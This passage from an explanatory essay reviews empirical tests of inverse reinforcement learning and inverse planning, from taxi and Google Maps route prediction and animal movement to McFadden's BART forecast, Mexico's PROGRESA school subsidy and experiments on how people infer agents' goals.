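Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They dropped trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each kind of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind.

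For each test trip, a model received the start and the destination and had to name the route.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax choice at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning fits a reward function under which the drivers' routes score clearly higher than the alternatives. The turn-by-turn softmax model comes from Bayesian IRL. The fastest-route model was not fitted to the drivers' data, so learning their preferences added up to ten percentage points to a simple rule that was already right 43% of the time.

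Maximum-entropy IRL also gave a typical real route nearly three times the probability that the turn-by-turn model did. Part of this advantage may come from Ziebart and colleagues considering only a limited set of reasonably good routes to save computation, which leaves more probability for each. None of the rival models learned from the drivers without using a reward, so the test doesn't show how much the reward itself helped.

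### Whether a new destination is a new situation

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) write in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper about the same drivers, that their model "generalizes to unseen situations". This is true in one sense, because many test trips presumably ended where no training trip had. A lookup table covering every combination of 900,000 possible turns and 300,000 destinations would need 270 billion entries, nearly all of them empty. The reward needs only 22 weights, because a new destination changes only where the planner has to end up.

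This is a mild change for a reward, though, because the roads are the same and the training trips already show how drivers weigh a mile of motorway against an extra left turn. Some of the ambiguity in the reward can't affect these forecasts, because without discounting, potential shaping adds the same total to every route between the same two points.

Demonstrated trips to many destinations are also less ambiguous than a single commute, because the bridge is quicker on some trips and slower on others. A new destination is therefore an easy test of transfer, and a closed bridge or a new toll would be a harder one. Ziebart and colleagues expected their approach to extend to road networks the model had never encountered, but all their test trips were in and around Pittsburgh.

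The model can also work backwards from a partial route to a likely destination. By Bayes' theorem,

*P*(destination | route so far) ∝ *P*(route so far | destination) × *P*(destination).

In one example, a taxi has driven west. This would be a very inefficient way to start a trip to any of the three eastern destinations, so the model divides nearly all the probability between the two western ones, mostly according to how often taxis go to each. Maximum-margin planning can't do this because it doesn't assign probabilities to routes.

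### Google Maps and a reward for every road

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a much larger test, with a worldwide map of 200 million states. Google's researchers trained their models on 110 million routes and evaluated them on 10 million others, with the two sets taken from different dates within the same two weeks. Few roads can have changed in that time, so the test measures how well the models fit route choices on a nearly unchanged road network.

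They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route. These are the results for driving in nine metropolitan areas:

| Model | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned reward, weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Learned reward, neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| Learned reward, neural network plus a separate value for each road segment | 50.3% |

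Worldwide, the last kind of reward raised the share from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in the nine areas, the gain was 24%.

The learned rewards in the table come from a new algorithm that assumes softmax choice for a driver's first few steps and the best route after that. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way, considering many nearby options and approximating the rest. But the evidence is slight, since maximum-entropy IRL with the same kind of reward matched almost as many routes (50.1%).

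The form of the reward mattered far more. Over half of the improvement over the hand-tuned penalties came from giving each road segment its own value. These values record that drivers use a road more or less than its features would suggest, but not why. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. The model learned a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the error. If someone then corrected the map, the bonus would remain and the road would look too attractive. A newly opened road would have no learned value of its own.

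The best single predictions and the best probabilities also came from different models. The model with a separate reward for each road segment and no neural network matched 49.3% of routes, against 45.5% for the weighted sum of features. But its average negative log-likelihood was higher, and therefore worse, at 26.7 against 3.9. The researchers reasonably chose their reward by accuracy because a navigation app needs one good route, but someone forecasting traffic would need the probabilities.

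The study includes one test in unfamiliar places. The researchers learned a separate reward for each region of the world, and the rewards were less accurate when applied to other regions. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but it could also come from local errors in the map, if training had adjusted the rewards to compensate for them.

The demonstrations come from people who were using the app's navigation at the time, so when the model matches a route, the driver may have preferred that route or may just have followed the app's directions.

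### Filling gaps in animal tracks

Records of an animal's movements sometimes have gaps because ecologists lose sight of it or a recording device fails. Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2018), in *Can AI predict animal movements?*, used IRL to fill such gaps for shearwaters, a kind of seabird. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rewards inferred in that study showed which features of the environment the birds preferred, and that males and females favoured different migration routes.

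Filling a gap is much like predicting a taxi's route, since the start and end are both known. Suppose a bird's track breaks off at *A* and resumes at *B*. In a maximum-entropy model with deterministic moves, the probability that the bird was at *x* at a given moment in between is

*Z*(*A*→*x*) × *Z*(*x*→*B*) / *Z*(*A*→*B*),

where each *Z* adds up exp(reward) over all the tracks between two points that take the right amount of time.

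The ambiguity of the reward does not affect how the gap is filled, because all the rewards in the feasible set give the same probability to every complete track. Their predictions could differ if someone built a wind farm on the migration route, because the old tracks may not show whether the birds value a stretch of sea for itself or for the fish in it.

### Mice whose goals change

A mouse may look for water, then go home to rest, then explore. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model this with a few "goal maps", each of which gives a value to every location. The reward at time *t* is

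*r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> α<sub>*k*,*t*</sub> *u*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*),

where *u*<sub>*k*</sub> is a map and α<sub>*k*,*t*</sub> is its current weight. The method assumes that the weights drift slowly, as thirst and tiredness do. This saves a lot of parameters. In a simulation with 25 locations and 50 time steps, a separate reward for every location and time would need 1,250 numbers, while two maps and their weights need 150.

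The method recovered the true maps and weights in that simulation. But the held-out likelihood was as high with three maps as with two, even though the simulated agent had only two. Predictive accuracy therefore isn't always enough to determine how many goals an animal has.

Ashwood and colleagues then used recordings of mice moving freely in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink at one port. For these mice, the method found one map with high reward at the water port and another with high reward at home. The researchers call these the "water" and "home" maps, but the names are their interpretation of the fitted rewards.

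Ashwood and colleagues compared their method's fit on held-out trajectories with that of two IRL methods that assume a fixed reward, and with random movement. Because random movement was the only alternative without a reward, the comparison can show whether changing goals predict behaviour better than fixed ones, but not whether goals predict it better than habits.

The method of Ke and colleagues switches between several rewards and has two kinds of memory. First, the chance of switching depends on the mouse's location, since a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the port will probably want something else. Second, the reward can depend on the last few locations. Ke and colleagues report that the method outperforms versions without memory in simulation and on two animal datasets. The main methods in that comparison are special cases of the new one and also use rewards, so the result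 is stronger evidence for including memory than for using rewards.

Neuroscientists have models without rewards that could serve as a stricter comparison. These models divide a recording into segments and predict each movement from the ones just before it. Ke and colleagues argue that they suit actions that last a few seconds, like grooming, but not the longer pursuit of a goal. That claim is plausible but worth testing, because the best predictor of Arctic ships' moves was a network with a memory and no reward.

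Moving the water port would test whether the inferred reward transfers. The water map assigns reward to a location, so it would still predict that thirsty mice go to the old corner. A reward for drinking would predict that they go to the new port once they have found it. Both rewards can fit the original recordings equally well.

Nobody knows a mouse's true reward, but inferred rewards can be compared with brain recordings. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from the behaviour of mice exploring an arena that offered no explicit reward, and compares them with recordings of dopamine in the animals' brains. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine signal. Because the dopamine recordings played no part in the inference, this comparison is the nearest equivalent to inspecting the mechanism behind the behaviour. However,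 that correlation accounts for only 9% of the variance, and dopamine is not a direct measure of reward.

Another possible check is to compare the reward maps that different methods infer from the same mice. Agreement between methods would be weaker evidence than agreement with dopamine, because methods that all assume softmax choice can be wrong in the same way.

### Passengers on a railway that had not opened

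Economists have used the same kind of inference to forecast the effects of real changes, then checked the forecasts against what happened. Daniel McFadden describes an early example in ACCESS Magazine (2002). In the early 1970s, while the San Francisco area was building BART, an electric railway, he set out to forecast how many people would take it to work.

The usual tool was the gravity model, which divides a city into zones and assumes that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden instead modelled individual choices. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and used softmax choice, which economists call multinomial logit, to estimate how their choices depended on features such as waiting time and the walk to the stop. The team could then describe BART by the same features and calculate how many people would choose it, much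 as the time reward gave a forecast for the commuter's new road. In 1975, with BART running, they interviewed the same people again.

| Journeys to work | Forecast | Outcome | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Shared car | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. McFadden's was much closer, but its near-perfect accuracy was partly luck, since his other three forecasts were wrong by an average of 2.7 percentage points. He admits in ACCESS Magazine that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus after BART opened.

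The softmax formula itself may have contributed to the error about buses. It assumes that a new option reduces each person's probability of choosing every existing option by the same proportion. A train probably attracts bus passengers more than drivers, so the formula would predict too many bus passengers and too few drivers, as the forecast did. The red-bus/blue-bus problem is an extreme case of the same error.

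The BART forecast is also a single case, and it is famous partly because it was so accurate, so it shouldn't be treated as typical. According to another article in ACCESS Magazine, few later forecasts for American rail systems came close to the actual numbers, although McFadden's models were publicly available. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* cites a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of all ten federally funded rail projects then running, which found that forecasts exceeded ridership by an average of 65%. Planners may have used other methods or had reasons to be optimistic, so these figures don't show that utility models fail.

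### Forecasts with and without a utility function

McFadden used an official forecast for comparison, which he considered partly boosterism. A stricter test fits a model with a utility function and a statistical model without one to the same data, then compares how well they predict behaviour after conditions change. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes two earlier attempts at such a test.

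Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) studied a firm that offered workers over 55 a retirement bonus in 1982. They used earlier data to estimate a model in which workers plan ahead and a probit model, which relates departures directly to workers' circumstances. The planning model forecast the effect of the bonus better.

Keane and Wolpin (1997) used data on young men up to the age of 26 to forecast their jobs at older ages, with mixed results. The planning model did better for white-collar work and the statistical model did better for blue-collar work. A version of the planning model in which people ignored the future didn't give credible forecasts. Todd and Wolpin think this kind of test can't distinguish between models very well, because occupations follow strong trends with age and the models had those trends built in. The pension bonus was a harder test because it changed the incentives.

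### Paying families to keep children in school

Todd and Wolpin had a better opportunity in PROGRESA, a programme Mexico began in the late 1990s that paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The government randomly assigned 506 villages either to receive the programme or to serve as a comparison group. Payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of a family's income, and were mostly for schooling.

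Todd and Wolpin estimated their model only from families that had received no payments. In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each older child will study, work or stay at home. Each family belongs to one of three hidden types with different preferences, as in a mixture model.

No family in these data had ever received a school subsidy, but children's wages varied, and a child at school gives up a wage. A family's response to wages therefore shows how much money it takes to change its decision about school. If a child could earn 300 pesos by working, a subsidy of 100 pesos for attending school would reduce the financial advantage of work to 200 pesos, as would a 100-peso cut in the wage. The two are exactly equivalent if each extra peso is worth the same to the family, which was nearly true in Todd and Wolpin's estimates. To forecast the programme's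 effect, they added the payments to the family's budget and solved its planning problem again.

The table compares their forecasts with attendance in the subsidised villages in 1998.

| Children aged 12 to 15 | Forecast attendance | Actual attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Boys | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Girls behind in school | 72.3% | 71.4% |
| Boys behind in school | 72.9% | 71.6% |

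These forecasts were very accurate overall, but the errors were larger for some subgroups. At ages 14 and 15, the forecasts were wrong by 6 percentage points for girls and 4 for boys. They were 7 to 8 points too high for children who had finished primary school but were behind in school.

The random assignment also allows a check of the forecast change in attendance, which is a harder test than the level. In the experiment, the subsidy raised girls' attendance by 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the comparison, and the model forecast a rise of 10.1 points for girls in the subsidised villages. The model predicted a similar rise for boys, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The forecast level for boys was still accurate, apparently because the model also tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points, and the two errors roughly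 cancelled.

The measured effect for boys may itself be unreliable. Todd and Wolpin used only families without land, and in the full sample the effects for boys were larger, and similar to those for girls.

Success at this test is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to the original data would have been, because those data did not include the payments to families. Todd and Wolpin chose the form of the utility function partly by checking which versions fitted the original data, a common practice that they say weakens any later test on the same data.

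They also used the model to design a programme that Mexico hadn't tried. It would pay nothing for the third to fifth grades, which most children finish anyway, and 43% more for each later grade. The model predicts that this would cost the same per family but raise the gain in schooling by about a quarter, from 0.54 years per child to 0.68 for girls and 0.65 for boys.

Dropping the payments for early grades, without the higher payments for later grades, would lose about a third of the original gain. The loss comes from larger families, where money for a younger child's attendance makes it easier for an older one to stay in school instead of working. Families with one child would keep the full gain.

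The experiment provides only indirect evidence for this design, because every subsidised village received the original payments. The forecast also depends on parents treating a peso of subsidy like a peso that a child earns. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2001) estimated a different model of the same programme, in which the two kinds of income can affect schooling differently. This required data from families who had already received the subsidy.

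## Experiments on how people predict what an agent will do

McFadden, like Todd and Wolpin, made forecasts by estimating people's preferences and then using those preferences to plan under new conditions. Some cognitive scientists think people predict each other in much the same way. On this account, called *inverse planning*, an observer has a mental model of how goals lead to actions and works backwards from someone's actions to their goal. IRL is then a theory about the observer, and researchers test it against the observer's judgments.

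*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models an observer who uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goal from its actions, much as Ziebart and colleagues inferred a taxi's likely destination from its route so far. The probability of the actions given each goal comes from a softmax planner that penalises each step until the agent reaches its goal. This is Bayesian IRL with a short list of goals in place of all possible rewards.

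Suppose an agent walks round the end of a wall that has a gap in it, and its goal is equally likely beforehand to be A or B. Getting to A takes 12 steps round the wall and 13 through the gap, while getting to B takes 14 steps round the wall and 12 through the gap. If each step has a reward of −1 and the temperature is 1, an agent heading for A goes round with probability 0.73 and an agent heading for B with probability 0.12. An observer who sees it go round should give A a probability of 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. If the wall had no gap, the agent would have to go round whatever its goal, and A and B would remain equally likely. To predict the next move, the observer averages the planner's predictions for A and B, weighted by the probability of each goal.

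### Animated figures in a maze

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a grid with three marked goals, and told them that each dot was an intelligent alien. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely the alien was to have had each goal in mind at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people predicted the path an alien would take from a new starting point.

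The researchers compared people's ratings with three inverse-planning models and a simple heuristic. In one model the agent has a single fixed goal, in another its goal can change at any step, and in the third it may visit a subgoal on the way to its goal. The heuristic uses only the last move and selects the goal the agent moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with the ratings.

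| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, because the last move and the whole path usually suggest the same goal. The clearest evidence against the heuristic comes from a few trials in which the last move and the whole path didn't suggest the same goal. In some of these, the dot had gone round a wall with a gap, and its latest moves suited goals A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an agent heading for B would have used the gap. The changing-goal model predicted this, but the heuristic predicted about equal ratings for A and B.

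### Predicting the next path

The third experiment comes closest to testing transfer. Participants watched an alien take up to four paths to the same goal, then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect path from a new starting point. If the earlier paths had all made an unnecessary detour through the same spot, people expected the alien to go there again. If a wall had made the detours necessary, or the detours had no spot in common, they expected a direct path.

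The subgoal model made the same predictions. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted further changes of goal rather than another visit to the same spot.

No single model was best in all three experiments, so the results support inverse planning as a framework more than any particular version of it. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen. In each experiment, the model that gave the animations the highest probability also best matched people's judgments. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results.

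A new starting point is also a mild change, like a new destination for a taxi driver. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) had already used the framework to predict what an agent does when the constraints on it change. Baker and colleagues report that this earlier model fitted adults' predictions and was broadly consistent with infants' inferences. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others, infants aged six to 12 months expected a moving shape to still take the most efficient route to its goal after the environment changed.

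### Inferring a goal or copying similar cases

An observer could also predict an agent by remembering what it did in similar situations, as behavioural cloning does. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared this with IRL as an account of how people extend a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour to new states. The comparison matters to developers choosing examples that summarise an agent's behaviour for users. If users infer a reward, the examples should narrow down what that reward could be, but if users copy, the examples should resemble the states in which they will have to predict the agent's actions.

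Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people for two tasks. In one, an agent moved around a 9-by-9 grid of coloured tiles, and each colour had its own reward. In the other, an agent treated simulated HIV patients, using six measurements from blood tests to decide which of two drugs to give, if any. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs. Each participant saw examples that an algorithm had chosen to suit either IRL or imitation. Participants then predicted the agent's action in nine other states and described how they had decided.

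| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Correct with examples chosen for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| Correct with examples chosen for IRL | 33% | 37% |
| Participants who described copying similar cases | 78% | 15% |
| Participants who described inferring a goal | one person | 27% |

Imitation was clearly the better account of people's predictions in the HIV task. In the grid task, most people described their method too vaguely to classify, but the 20 who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. This doesn't prove that inferring the goal made people more accurate, since attentive people may have been better at both finding the goal and describing it.

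The two tasks differ in what people know about the dynamics. Anyone can see where a step on a grid leads, but few people know what a drug will do to six blood measurements. Someone who doesn't know the dynamics can't plan, so knowing the reward wouldn't help them predict. Looking for a similar patient is sensible in that case. Lage and colleagues expected the complicated dynamics to make IRL harder for people. They suggest that unfamiliarity with the subject may also matter, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

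People did much worse than the algorithms, which predicted 67% to 100% of the same actions from examples chosen for them. Some participants thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by colour. They had inferred a goal from the wrong feature, so their predictions would probably fail if the colours were rearranged.

### When an agent doesn't see the way through

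As with the person who walked to the closed café, an observer who overestimates what an agent knows can infer the wrong reward. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, therefore infer two things at once, the reward *R* and the simplified dynamics *T̃* that the agent plans with:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | path) ∝ *P*(path | *R*, *T̃*) × *P*(*R*, *T̃*).

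The test used mazes built from dark blue blocks, some of which have light blue notches that a walker can pass through. Some of the simulated walkers treat even the notched blocks as solid. One such walker prefers a pink goal to a yellow one, but in two of the three mazes the only way to the pink goal is through a notch, so it goes to the yellow goal in those two and to the pink goal in the third.

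To see why assuming the wrong concepts leads an observer to infer the wrong reward, suppose a walker goes to its preferred goal 90% of the time when it thinks both are within reach. An observer who assumes the walker understands notches will think it chose freely all three times. Under that assumption, the probability of its going to yellow twice and pink once, in the order recorded, is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it prefers pink and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if it prefers yellow. With even prior odds, the observer will be 90% sure that the walker prefers yellow.

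Another observer thinks the walker is as likely to ignore notches as not. If it ignores them, it had no choice in two of the mazes, and only the trip to pink is informative. The record then has a probability of 0.9 if the walker prefers pink and 0.1 if it prefers yellow. After combining all four possibilities, this observer is 83% sure that the walker prefers pink.

If someone showed the walker how notches work, the first observer would expect it to keep going to yellow, while the second would expect it to switch to pink. Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a policy can do if it is based on the wrong dynamics. This limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², so it is about 110 times higher for a discount factor γ of 0.99 than for 0.9. Misunderstandings can therefore reduce performance much more in tasks that require planning far ahead.

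In their simulations, an algorithm that inferred only the walker's reward was confidently wrong about this walker, and one that also inferred the walker's concepts was right. They then asked 100 people about four walkers. 70% correctly said that this one preferred pink, and at least 98% were right about each of the other three. People's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the algorithm that inferred both and 0.76 with the reward-only one, but each correlation is based on only four data points.

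The instructions also warned participants that walkers might overlook notches and said that each walker would choose its preferred goal if it seemed accessible. The experiment therefore shows that people can take someone's limited understanding into account, but not how often they would do so without being prompted. Observers also don't usually have a list of just two possible misunderstandings to choose from.

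### Newer tests with stronger rivals

In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) used people handling toy blocks as the agents, instead of dots. Participants saw arrangements of blocks and judged, for example, which of two arrangements a person was trying to build, or whether the person had used one hand or two. Their model plans with a simulated body and simulated physics, so its plans can make use of the way removing one block makes those above it fall.

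The planner with physics had a correlation with people's judgments of 0.88 for goals and first actions and 0.93 for the number of hands. It matched people better than the same planner without physics, simple rules without a planner, and GPT-5, an older OpenAI model. Some of the rules were crude, such as assuming two hands whenever more than one block had moved, so beating them is only modest evidence for planning. The scores measure similarity to people's judgments, so GPT-5's lower score doesn't show that its answers were less reasonable.

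Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, asked 1,554 people about everyday stories. In one, two people bite from the same burrito. An observer might treat this as a direct sign that they are close, but inverse planning treats it as a choice with

utility = desire for the food − effort − discomfort,

where discomfort is lower between people who are close. Sharing should then be weaker evidence of closeness if the two really want the burrito or the nearest knife is a long way off. The participants' judgments followed this pattern. A model that used only the link between intimate acts and closeness predicted that sharing would suggest closeness, but not how the strength of that evidence would vary.

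Across the three pairs of experiments, the full model's predictions had correlations of about 0.99 with people's average judgments. Chen and colleagues also used the weights they had estimated from the food stories to predict judgments about other kinds of closeness, such as sharing a bed or discussing salaries. The correlation was 0.977, compared with 0.988 for weights fitted to the new stories. The model of the observers transferred well to these other kinds of closeness, but the researchers did not ask people to predict what the characters would do next.

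In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of later actions using a method that doesn't need to infer a reward. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Their method, ROTE, has a language model write short programs that could have produced the observed actions. It then weights each program by how well it accounts for those actions, and uses the best programs to predict later ones.

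Ten people acted out ten scripts in a grid world, such as patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of this behaviour and predicted the next five actions. ROTE was about as accurate as these observers overall. It was more accurate than behavioural cloning and *AutoToM* (2025), an automated form of inverse planning that uses a language model to generate possible goals and beliefs for the agent. ROTE outperformed people on some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, but people were much better at predicting the clockwise patrol and the pink-block task.

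In a separate test, ROTE predicted a scripted agent's next ten actions in one layout after observing the agent in another. It was less accurate than in the original layout but still more accurate than the other methods tested. This suggests that a rule like "patrol anticlockwise" can transfer to a new layout, as a reward can. The test favoured ROTE because the agents were following short programs. Some of those programs also contained goals, such as finding all the green blocks, and searched for a route to them. Jha and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether people reason about others in terms of programs like these.

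### Goals that only the observer supplies

Baker and colleagues produced the path of each dot in the animations by choosing a destination and a route, then told participants that they were watching intelligent aliens. The dots had no rewards, so the correlation of 0.97 is good evidence only about how participants interpreted them.

When the agent is a person, human observers and an IRL algorithm may likewise infer the same reward only because both assume that people act roughly rationally. Baker and colleagues themselves suggest that our mental models of other people may be simpler than the people, just as our intuitions about physics are simpler than physics.

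Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone can't reveal values, so IRL researchers need outside evidence about how people's values lead to their actions. Studies of how people judge each other could supply some of this evidence, but researchers would have to check those judgments in cases where they already know the agent's reward. In one such case, Lage and colleagues' coloured grid, people correctly predicted fewer than four in ten of the agent's actions.
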